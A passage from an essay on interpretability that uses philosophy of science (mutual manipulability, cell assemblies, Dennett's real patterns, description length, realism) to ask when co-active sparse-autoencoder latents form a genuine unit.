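Craver's test of mutual manipulability asks which parts of a system contribute to something it does. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, state it as three conditions that are together sufficient:

- The component is part of the system.
- Some change to what the component does changes what the system does.
- Some change to what the system does changes what the component does.

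Philosophers give the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. Inhibiting a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML should prevent the retreat, and making the worm retreat by touching its head should activate the neuron. Many of the worm's other parts fail the test because they contribute nothing to this movement.

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nothing can meet the third condition. Craver took his idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. But a system's behaviour cannot change unless the behaviour of some of its parts also changes, and most philosophers of mechanism deny that wholes cause changes in their own parts. Anything that changes the whole must therefore affect some of the parts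 by a route that does not go through the whole, which Woodward's definition forbids.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it, because certain cells release potassium ions. The touch causes both the folding and the release, so it is not an intervention on the folding alone. Krickel summarises the general objection as inconsistency, because the test uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal.

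Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention on a whole fat-handed when it unavoidably changes a part as well. They treat this as evidence, arguing that if the part and the whole also satisfy a suitably revised version of mutual manipulability, the best explanation is that the part helps to constitute the whole. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, discuss a related proposal in which constitution explains why no experiment can separate the part from the whole.

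Craver and colleagues respond by redescribing the experiments. Someone who touches the worm's head intervenes on the input to the process, not on the whole process, and then measures the neuron and the final movement. No whole has to act on its own part. Applied to the latents for Texas in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their three experiments would be:

- *Inhibition*: ask the question, ablate the group and see whether the answer "Austin" disappears.
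- *Stimulation*: activate the group when the prompt doesn't mention Dallas and see whether "Austin" appears.
- *Activation*: ask the question normally and check that the group becomes active while the model produces "Austin".

Together, these would show that the group lies causally between the question and the answer. Craver and colleagues also require that the activity researchers impose be of the same kind as the activity that occurs naturally, and overlap with it in size. Otherwise the experiments may concern different processes. For example, stimulating the worm's neuron hard enough can kill the neuron, which brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot do.

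Steering experiments can easily break this requirement. A search for the best strength, like Birardi and Paulo's, could select one outside the range the network produces by itself. Researchers could compare the steered activations with recorded ones and report whether the effect still occurs at natural strengths and proportions.

Even a perfect result would show only that the group belongs to the mechanism for naming capitals. Latents for "Texas" and latents for "capital" could all pass because the model needs both, but this would not make them a single component. Craver and colleagues define every mechanism by what it does, so on their view there is no mechanism of the worm in general. Anyone who claims that latents form a unit should likewise specify the behaviour, and the aggregation condition must also hold if one number is to replace the members.

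Williams and colleagues draw on the same philosophical work to explain why a mechanism can have units of several sizes. Biologists can treat a firing neuron as one component or ask how its ion channels produce the firing. Williams and colleagues argue that neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other, and that researchers' goals determine which one matters in practice. A group of latents could therefore be one component in an explanation of how a model names capitals, and a mechanism with its own parts in a more detailed explanation.

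### Assemblies and the cells that read them

Neuroscientists faced the problem of co-active units long before SAEs existed. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together could then form a "cell assembly", which can act briefly as a closed system and stay active after the stimulus ends.

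Hebb's idea concerns the links among an assembly's members. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argued in *Neural Syntax* (2010) that researchers can identify an assembly only from the perspective of a reader, a downstream neuron or other mechanism that responds to the members' joint activity. If there is no reader, the cells a researcher has grouped may merely happen to fire at similar times.

What counts as "together" also depends on the component that reads the signals. Suppose a downstream neuron fires only if three signals reach it within 20 milliseconds. It will fire if they arrive at 0, 5 and 12 milliseconds, but not at 0, 40 and 80. A researcher who counts activity in 100-millisecond blocks would record co-activation in both cases. Similarly, in a transformer, an MLP neuron reads from one token position, while an attention head can combine information from many. Whether researchers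 should count co-activations on one token or across a passage therefore depends on which later component they think uses the group.

Experiments on mice support both parts of the idea. In *Imprinting and Recalling Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016) repeatedly used light to activate the same neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons began to fire together spontaneously and still did so on later days. Stimulating a single member could then reactivate the whole ensemble, which is called pattern completion. The cells were therefore linked, as Hebb's theory predicts, and did not just respond to the same images.

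*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such ensembles affect behaviour. Mice had learned to respond to one image and not to another. Stimulating just two neurons able to complete the pattern recalled the ensemble for the rewarded image and improved the animals' performance. It could also make them respond correctly with no image on the screen. This is much better evidence of a unit than co-activation alone, because some later part of the brain must have responded to the recalled activity. It doesn't show which cells responded, or whether they needed every member of the ensemble.

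Researchers could try a similar experiment on latents by activating two members of a group in one layer and checking whether the others appear in a later layer. They would need controls, because overlapping decoder directions could make the other latents fire through interference, even if nothing links them. The residual stream also copies the imposed signal forward, so only members that the researchers did not activate would count as evidence.

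The reader standard may seem too easy to satisfy, since later components of a network can read from every direction in the residual stream. A stricter version requires a reader whose response to the members together could not be predicted from its responses to each one alone. Two latents meet this standard for a neuron that adds their activations, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. If each latent has an activation of 1, the neuron outputs 0 for either one alone and 0.5 for both.

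One neuron may respond to a group of latents together while another responds to only one of them, so the group can be a unit for the first reader and not for the second. Buzsáki's view allows this, which is a reason to name the reader when claiming that a group is a unit. His view also fits the account of representation that Williams and colleagues take from philosophy, in which a representation's function is to carry information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On this account, if no later part of the network uses the group's joint activity, the group as a whole represents nothing, even if a researcher can decode something from it.

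### What co-activation can and cannot supply

The standards ask for different evidence, and a group can meet one while failing another:

| Standard | Evidence it requires | Does co-activation alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | That the latents exist | Not needed, since every set qualifies |
| Nihilism | None would be enough | No |
| Restricted composition | A relation that makes separate things compose something | No, unless someone can defend co-activation as that relation |
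| Homeostatic property cluster | Frequent co-occurrence and a mechanism that produces it | Only the co-occurrence |
| Stable property cluster | Many subsets that predict most of the group, robustly enough for the purpose | Partly: counts of larger combinations show prediction in one sample, but not robustness |
| Near-decomposability | Strong interactions within the group and weak ones outside it | No, because shared causes can also produce co-activation |
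| Matched experiments on a mechanism | Inhibition, stimulation and natural activation, with matching activity | Only part of the evidence on natural activation |
| Assembly with a reader | A later component that responds to the members jointly | No, because the counts do not include any reader's response |

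## Is a group a fact about the network or a convenience of description?

Most of these standards are based on how a group's members are related. Another approach is to check whether naming the group shortens a description of the network's activity. If it does, the group may be a real pattern in that activity, or the name may only be a convenient shorthand.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) offers a test based on the length of descriptions. His example uses six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program printed them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and adding random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture with little noise can be sent in fewer bits by giving the rule for the bars and listing the dots that break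 it. As the noise increases, the list grows, and for the noisiest picture this message is no shorter than 900 bits.

By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are therefore real in the clearer pictures but not in the noisiest one, even though the same program produced all the pictures.

Dennett also discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. The rule is defined only in terms of cells, but people who watch the grid soon start talking about "gliders", five-cell shapes that move across it. Someone who tracks gliders can predict what the grid will do, with a small risk of error, without working out the state of every cell. A group of latents could be real in the same way, even though an SAE computes each latent separately.

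A pattern can pass this test however it arose. Dennett made a second set of pictures by starting with blurred bars and repeatedly sharpening them, and he argues that it can be rational to describe both sets as bars. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as Dennett presents him, holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Their disagreement matters for groups of latents because joint activation may come from the network, the text or the SAE. For Dennett, a shorter description is enough in all three cases, but a group would tell a researcher how the network works only if the joint activation came from the network.

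As McAllister recounts, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted real patterns, with a stricter test, in 2007 as part of structural realism, the view that science describes the structure of the world. They require a pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases outside the original data, and non-redundant, meaning that something would be impossible to track without it. A group found in news reports would have to predict activations in new text and capture something that separate descriptions of its members miss. Smoke and siren latents could pass even this test, because their link is a real and useful pattern in reports of city fires.

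### Does the choice of code decide the answer?

Any message can be short if the sender and receiver agree on the right code. They could call the noisiest picture "F" and send a single letter. Dennett replies that the code must be able to name every possible picture of 900 dots, which takes 900 bits in the worst case. A fair measure of the message's length therefore has to include the code.

Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion for real patterns from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount hardly matters for a very large body of data, but it could be larger than the saving if grouping a pair of latents saves only a few hundred bits.

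With latents, the choice of dictionary is a bigger problem than the choice of code. If an SAE merges "red" and "square" into one latent, there is no joint activation to compress. A short description of latent activations is therefore a fact about the network as seen through one SAE, and it may not hold for a different SAE.

### When a group pays for itself

The minimum description length principle turns Dennett's test into arithmetic. It prefers the description that takes the fewest bits in total, including the bits needed to state the description's own rules. If a latent is active on a share $p$ of tokens, the best code for recording whether it is active uses on average

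$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. The two rare latents in the earlier table of invented pairs were active on 100 and 80 of 10,000 tokens, and on 60 of these together. Separate codes cost $H(0.01) + H(0.008)$, or 0.081 + 0.067 = 0.148 bits per token. A joint code instead uses one message for each of four outcomes: both active (60 tokens), only the first (40), only the second (20) and neither (9,880). This costs 0.111 bits per token.

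The saving of 0.037 bits is the latents' mutual information, $I(A;B)$. Over $N$ tokens, the group pays for itself if

$$N \cdot I(A;B) > C$$

where $C$ is the cost of stating the group. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, naming one pair takes 27 bits. The joint code also has to state how many tokens the two latents share, which takes about 6 bits here. The group therefore costs about 33 bits and saves 367 over 10,000 tokens, so it would pay for itself in fewer than 1,000.

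The same calculation for the other invented pairs, and for two latents that each fire once, on the same token, gives:

| Pair | Separate codes (bits per token) | Joint code (bits per token) | Saving over 10,000 tokens | Cost of stating the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare latents | 0.148 | 0.111 | 367 bits | 33 bits |
| Two common latents | 2.000 | 1.971 | 290 bits | 39 bits |
| A general latent and a specific one inside it | 0.514 | 0.498 | 168 bits | 33 bits |
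| Two latents that fire once, together | 0.003 | 0.001 | 15 bits | 28 bits |

The pair that fires once had the highest pointwise mutual information, 13.3 bits, but defining it as a group adds more to the description than it saves. Counting the length of the definition therefore guards against chance coincidences, but not against weak links. The two common latents coincide only a fifth more often than chance, yet grouping them saves nearly as much as grouping the rare pair because they are active so often. With enough text, grouping latents that have any real dependence, however slight, will eventually shorten the description.

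A full description of a group needs many more probabilities as the group grows. Ten latents have 1,024 possible combinations of active and inactive members, so a full joint code needs 1,023 probabilities, compared with 10 for separate codes. A simpler joint code could use a single switch for whether the group is on, plus each member's probability of firing in either case. That takes only 21 probabilities, but it works well only if the switch explains most of the co-activation among the members. A group that passes this harder test behaves more like a single unit, at least in the recorded activations.

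These figures also ignore how strongly each latent fires. For the "some of" and "all of" latents, the relative strengths carry much of the meaning, which a code that records only whether each latent is active would lose.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose among SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to a friend, who receives the latents' activations and a decoder that rebuilds the vectors. The decoder needs sending only once, so with enough data the activations account for most of the cost. If $L_0$ latents are active on a token, the dictionary has $D$ latents and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

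$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per activation, it needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the model's 768 numbers directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would need 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variation.

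A test of the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Wide, very sparse SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits from the training set, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. This is encouraging, but pen strokes are an unusually clear case of a sensible level between wholes and fragments.

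The most relevant result for groups concerns two properties, A and B, that sometimes occur together. An SAE could use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer latents active on average, so it is always the sparser choice. It gives a shorter description only when A and B are strongly correlated. It shortens the description from 0.148 to 0.111 bits per token for one rare pair, but lengthens it from 2.00 to 2.33 bits for one common pair.

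The measure therefore reduces the bias towards combined latents, but a combined latent for smoke and sirens still scores better if the two coincide often enough. The measure also barely detects absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code, which includes "bird" only when "animal" is active, is always shorter than one with separate latents for birds and all other animals. For the general and specific pair, however, the difference is only about 7 bits over 10,000 tokens.

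They also require independent additivity, meaning that people should be able to understand each latent separately and then add up the explanations. A group whose members make sense only together fails this requirement, but a whole tree or subspace can count as one item. Fel and colleagues later applied similar reasoning when they counted the bits that blocks of two to four dimensions save in a vision model.

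A short description may still explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original file but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

### Agreement between independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed robustness as a criterion: we should be more confident that something is real when several independent methods detect it. Suppose two methods each report a false group 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will report the same false group at most 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have the same cause, that figure can be as high as 10 per cent, in which case the second method adds no evidence. Two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty can share errors caused by that penalty, so their agreement is weak evidence that a group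 is real.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, provide a better test, because their method uses no SAE. They estimate how each component of a model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one token in one context. For token $y$ after context $x$, the response of component $C$ is its susceptibility:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

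Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, which the researchers vary around their trained values. $\phi_C$ measures the component's behaviour, $\ell_{xy}$ is the prediction loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. Each token in context has a list of susceptibilities, one for each component, and tokens with similar lists form clusters.

In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in context. One cluster contains opening brackets in function calls, and another contains opening brackets before the options in a list. A third contains different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. The clusters thus depend on a token's role as well as its identity.

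The researchers then looked for matching latents in SAEs for a larger model, Pythia-70M. A latent counted as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active, compared with its activity on nearby tokens, in at least 80 per cent of the cluster's examples that they checked. They found a match for 259 clusters, or 50.8 per cent. Almost all the matching latents were unusually active on less than 5 per cent of examples from other clusters.

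This is good evidence that the two methods pick out many of the same patterns, but some matches may be less specific than they seem. A latent that fires on every opening bracket would match the cluster for brackets in function calls, and it would rarely fire on other clusters because most contain no brackets. A stricter control would use examples of the same token from outside the cluster.

The match is also weak evidence about groups of latents, because each cluster is a set of tokens in context and was compared with one latent at a time. The unmatched half might include patterns that several latents represent jointly. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, since their method puts each example in only one cluster, while an SAE usually activates several latents on it.

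Both models learned from the same collection of text, so patterns in that text could produce the agreement between them. The theory behind the method predicts this, because it traces clusters to the reasons certain tokens follow certain contexts. A control experiment shows that the trained network matters too. When the researchers varied the weights with plain random noise instead of favouring weights that predict well, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The clusters therefore reflect what the model has learned about the text, but they don't show whether later layers use any particular group of latents as a whole.

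### Is there a true set of features?

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would list everything a network represents. Lewis Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis in his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The hypothesis is that networks compute entirely with directions in activation space, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If both claims were true, a group of latents would be a unit only when an SAE had split a single true feature. Any other group would be shorthand for several separate features.

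The case for the hypothesis rests on a successful prediction. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks gave researchers a reason to expect directions in superposition, and they then used SAEs to find many directions that made sense and changed a model's behaviour. Smith accepts this as good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. He denies that it shows they represent everything this way, because researchers may have found only the cases that suit their tools.

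He also doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". Some directions may lack a meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher would not learn the role of such a direction by reading the texts on which it is active.

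His most far-reaching argument comes from another of Dennett's ideas, tacit representation. A chess program can choose the better of two moves by searching 200 moves ahead, without storing the reason for its choice. Similarly, a network might produce legal knight moves through many small heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. If so, the rule would not appear as a latent or as a group of co-active latents, and even a complete dictionary would leave it out.

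A defender can reply that tacit knowledge in some places doesn't make explicit features elsewhere any less real. For example, Mistral represents days of the week on a circle, and moving the model's position on it changes the answer predictably. Smith can accept this, since he denies only that such features explain everything. He also regards features with several dimensions as evidence against a hypothesis about single directions. Widening the definition to include them would save the hypothesis but make it vaguer and harder to refute.

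If a true set of features exists, well-trained SAEs should converge on it. Smith wrote in an essay that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues have since found one favourable case, with TopK SAEs and equally common artificial features, but the same design missed most features when some were much more common than others. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama also learned mostly different latents with different random seeds. Poor tools could explain these failures, so they don't refute the hypothesis, but it has little direct support. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

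### Choosing the level of detail

Pragmatists advise researchers to choose the level of detail that suits the task, as Leask and colleagues advise for the size of an SAE. In an example Dennett takes from Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects has to track them one at a time, while an anteater only needs to know roughly where the ants are. Similarly, someone predicting the route of Gagvani and colleagues' simulated car could use four groups of latents, but someone looking for the cause of one wrong turn might need all 258.

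Dennett defends this freedom with an example of two people who bet on the next dot in a picture. One expects plain bars and accepts many errors, while the other has found a regularity in the errors and makes fewer of them, but works much harder. Both can win money, so both patterns are real. Dennett thinks that two such descriptions can disagree about particular cases without any deeper fact to settle which is right. In his example, two people predict a machine's behaviour equally well but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors.

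A grouping chosen for convenience still has to predict something. Dennett observes that astrology is popular and elaborate, but that nobody has become rich by betting on its patterns. A researcher who groups latents for steering should therefore be able to predict what steering the group will do, and on which inputs.

Critics of pragmatism can also object that a description may work well for one task and fail without warning on another. For example, treating features with opposite effects as one group may give good predictions on ordinary text but mislead someone who changes only one of the features. A pragmatist can answer that prediction and steering have different requirements. That answer is fair if researchers state the task when they name the group and do not use the name for other tasks.

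### Realism about explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that purposes shape explanations. Crude steering may need less precision than a safety guarantee, and a researcher who uses an SAE already assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions. Yet they are realists about what an explanation describes. They argue that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers can get closer to it or further away.

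Under their standard, explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must predict the network's final answers, and each of its intermediate steps must closely match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. An explanation that uses a "Texas" group would therefore have to predict what happens in the layers between "Dallas" and "Austin", as well as the answer "Austin".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this realism with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, scientific theories predict new observations so well that their success would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to the network, which has probably learned some of the real structure of the world if it predicts new data well. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the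 network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher claims, it is probably close to the network's own explanation.

The usual reply is that false theories can also be successful. Newton's physics made excellent predictions for two centuries although its account of space, time and gravity was wrong. A realist can say that Newton was approximately right, and that success is only meant to show approximate truth. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's ideal explanation is unique. Success alone gives little support for that conclusion, because two explanations may predict the same activations equally well.

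As with Fel and colleagues' blocks, any pair of axes in the weekday circle's plane describes the circle equally well, so no experiment on the network could show that one pair is the true one. But every pair spans the same plane, so a realist has better grounds for believing in the plane than in any particular direction within it.
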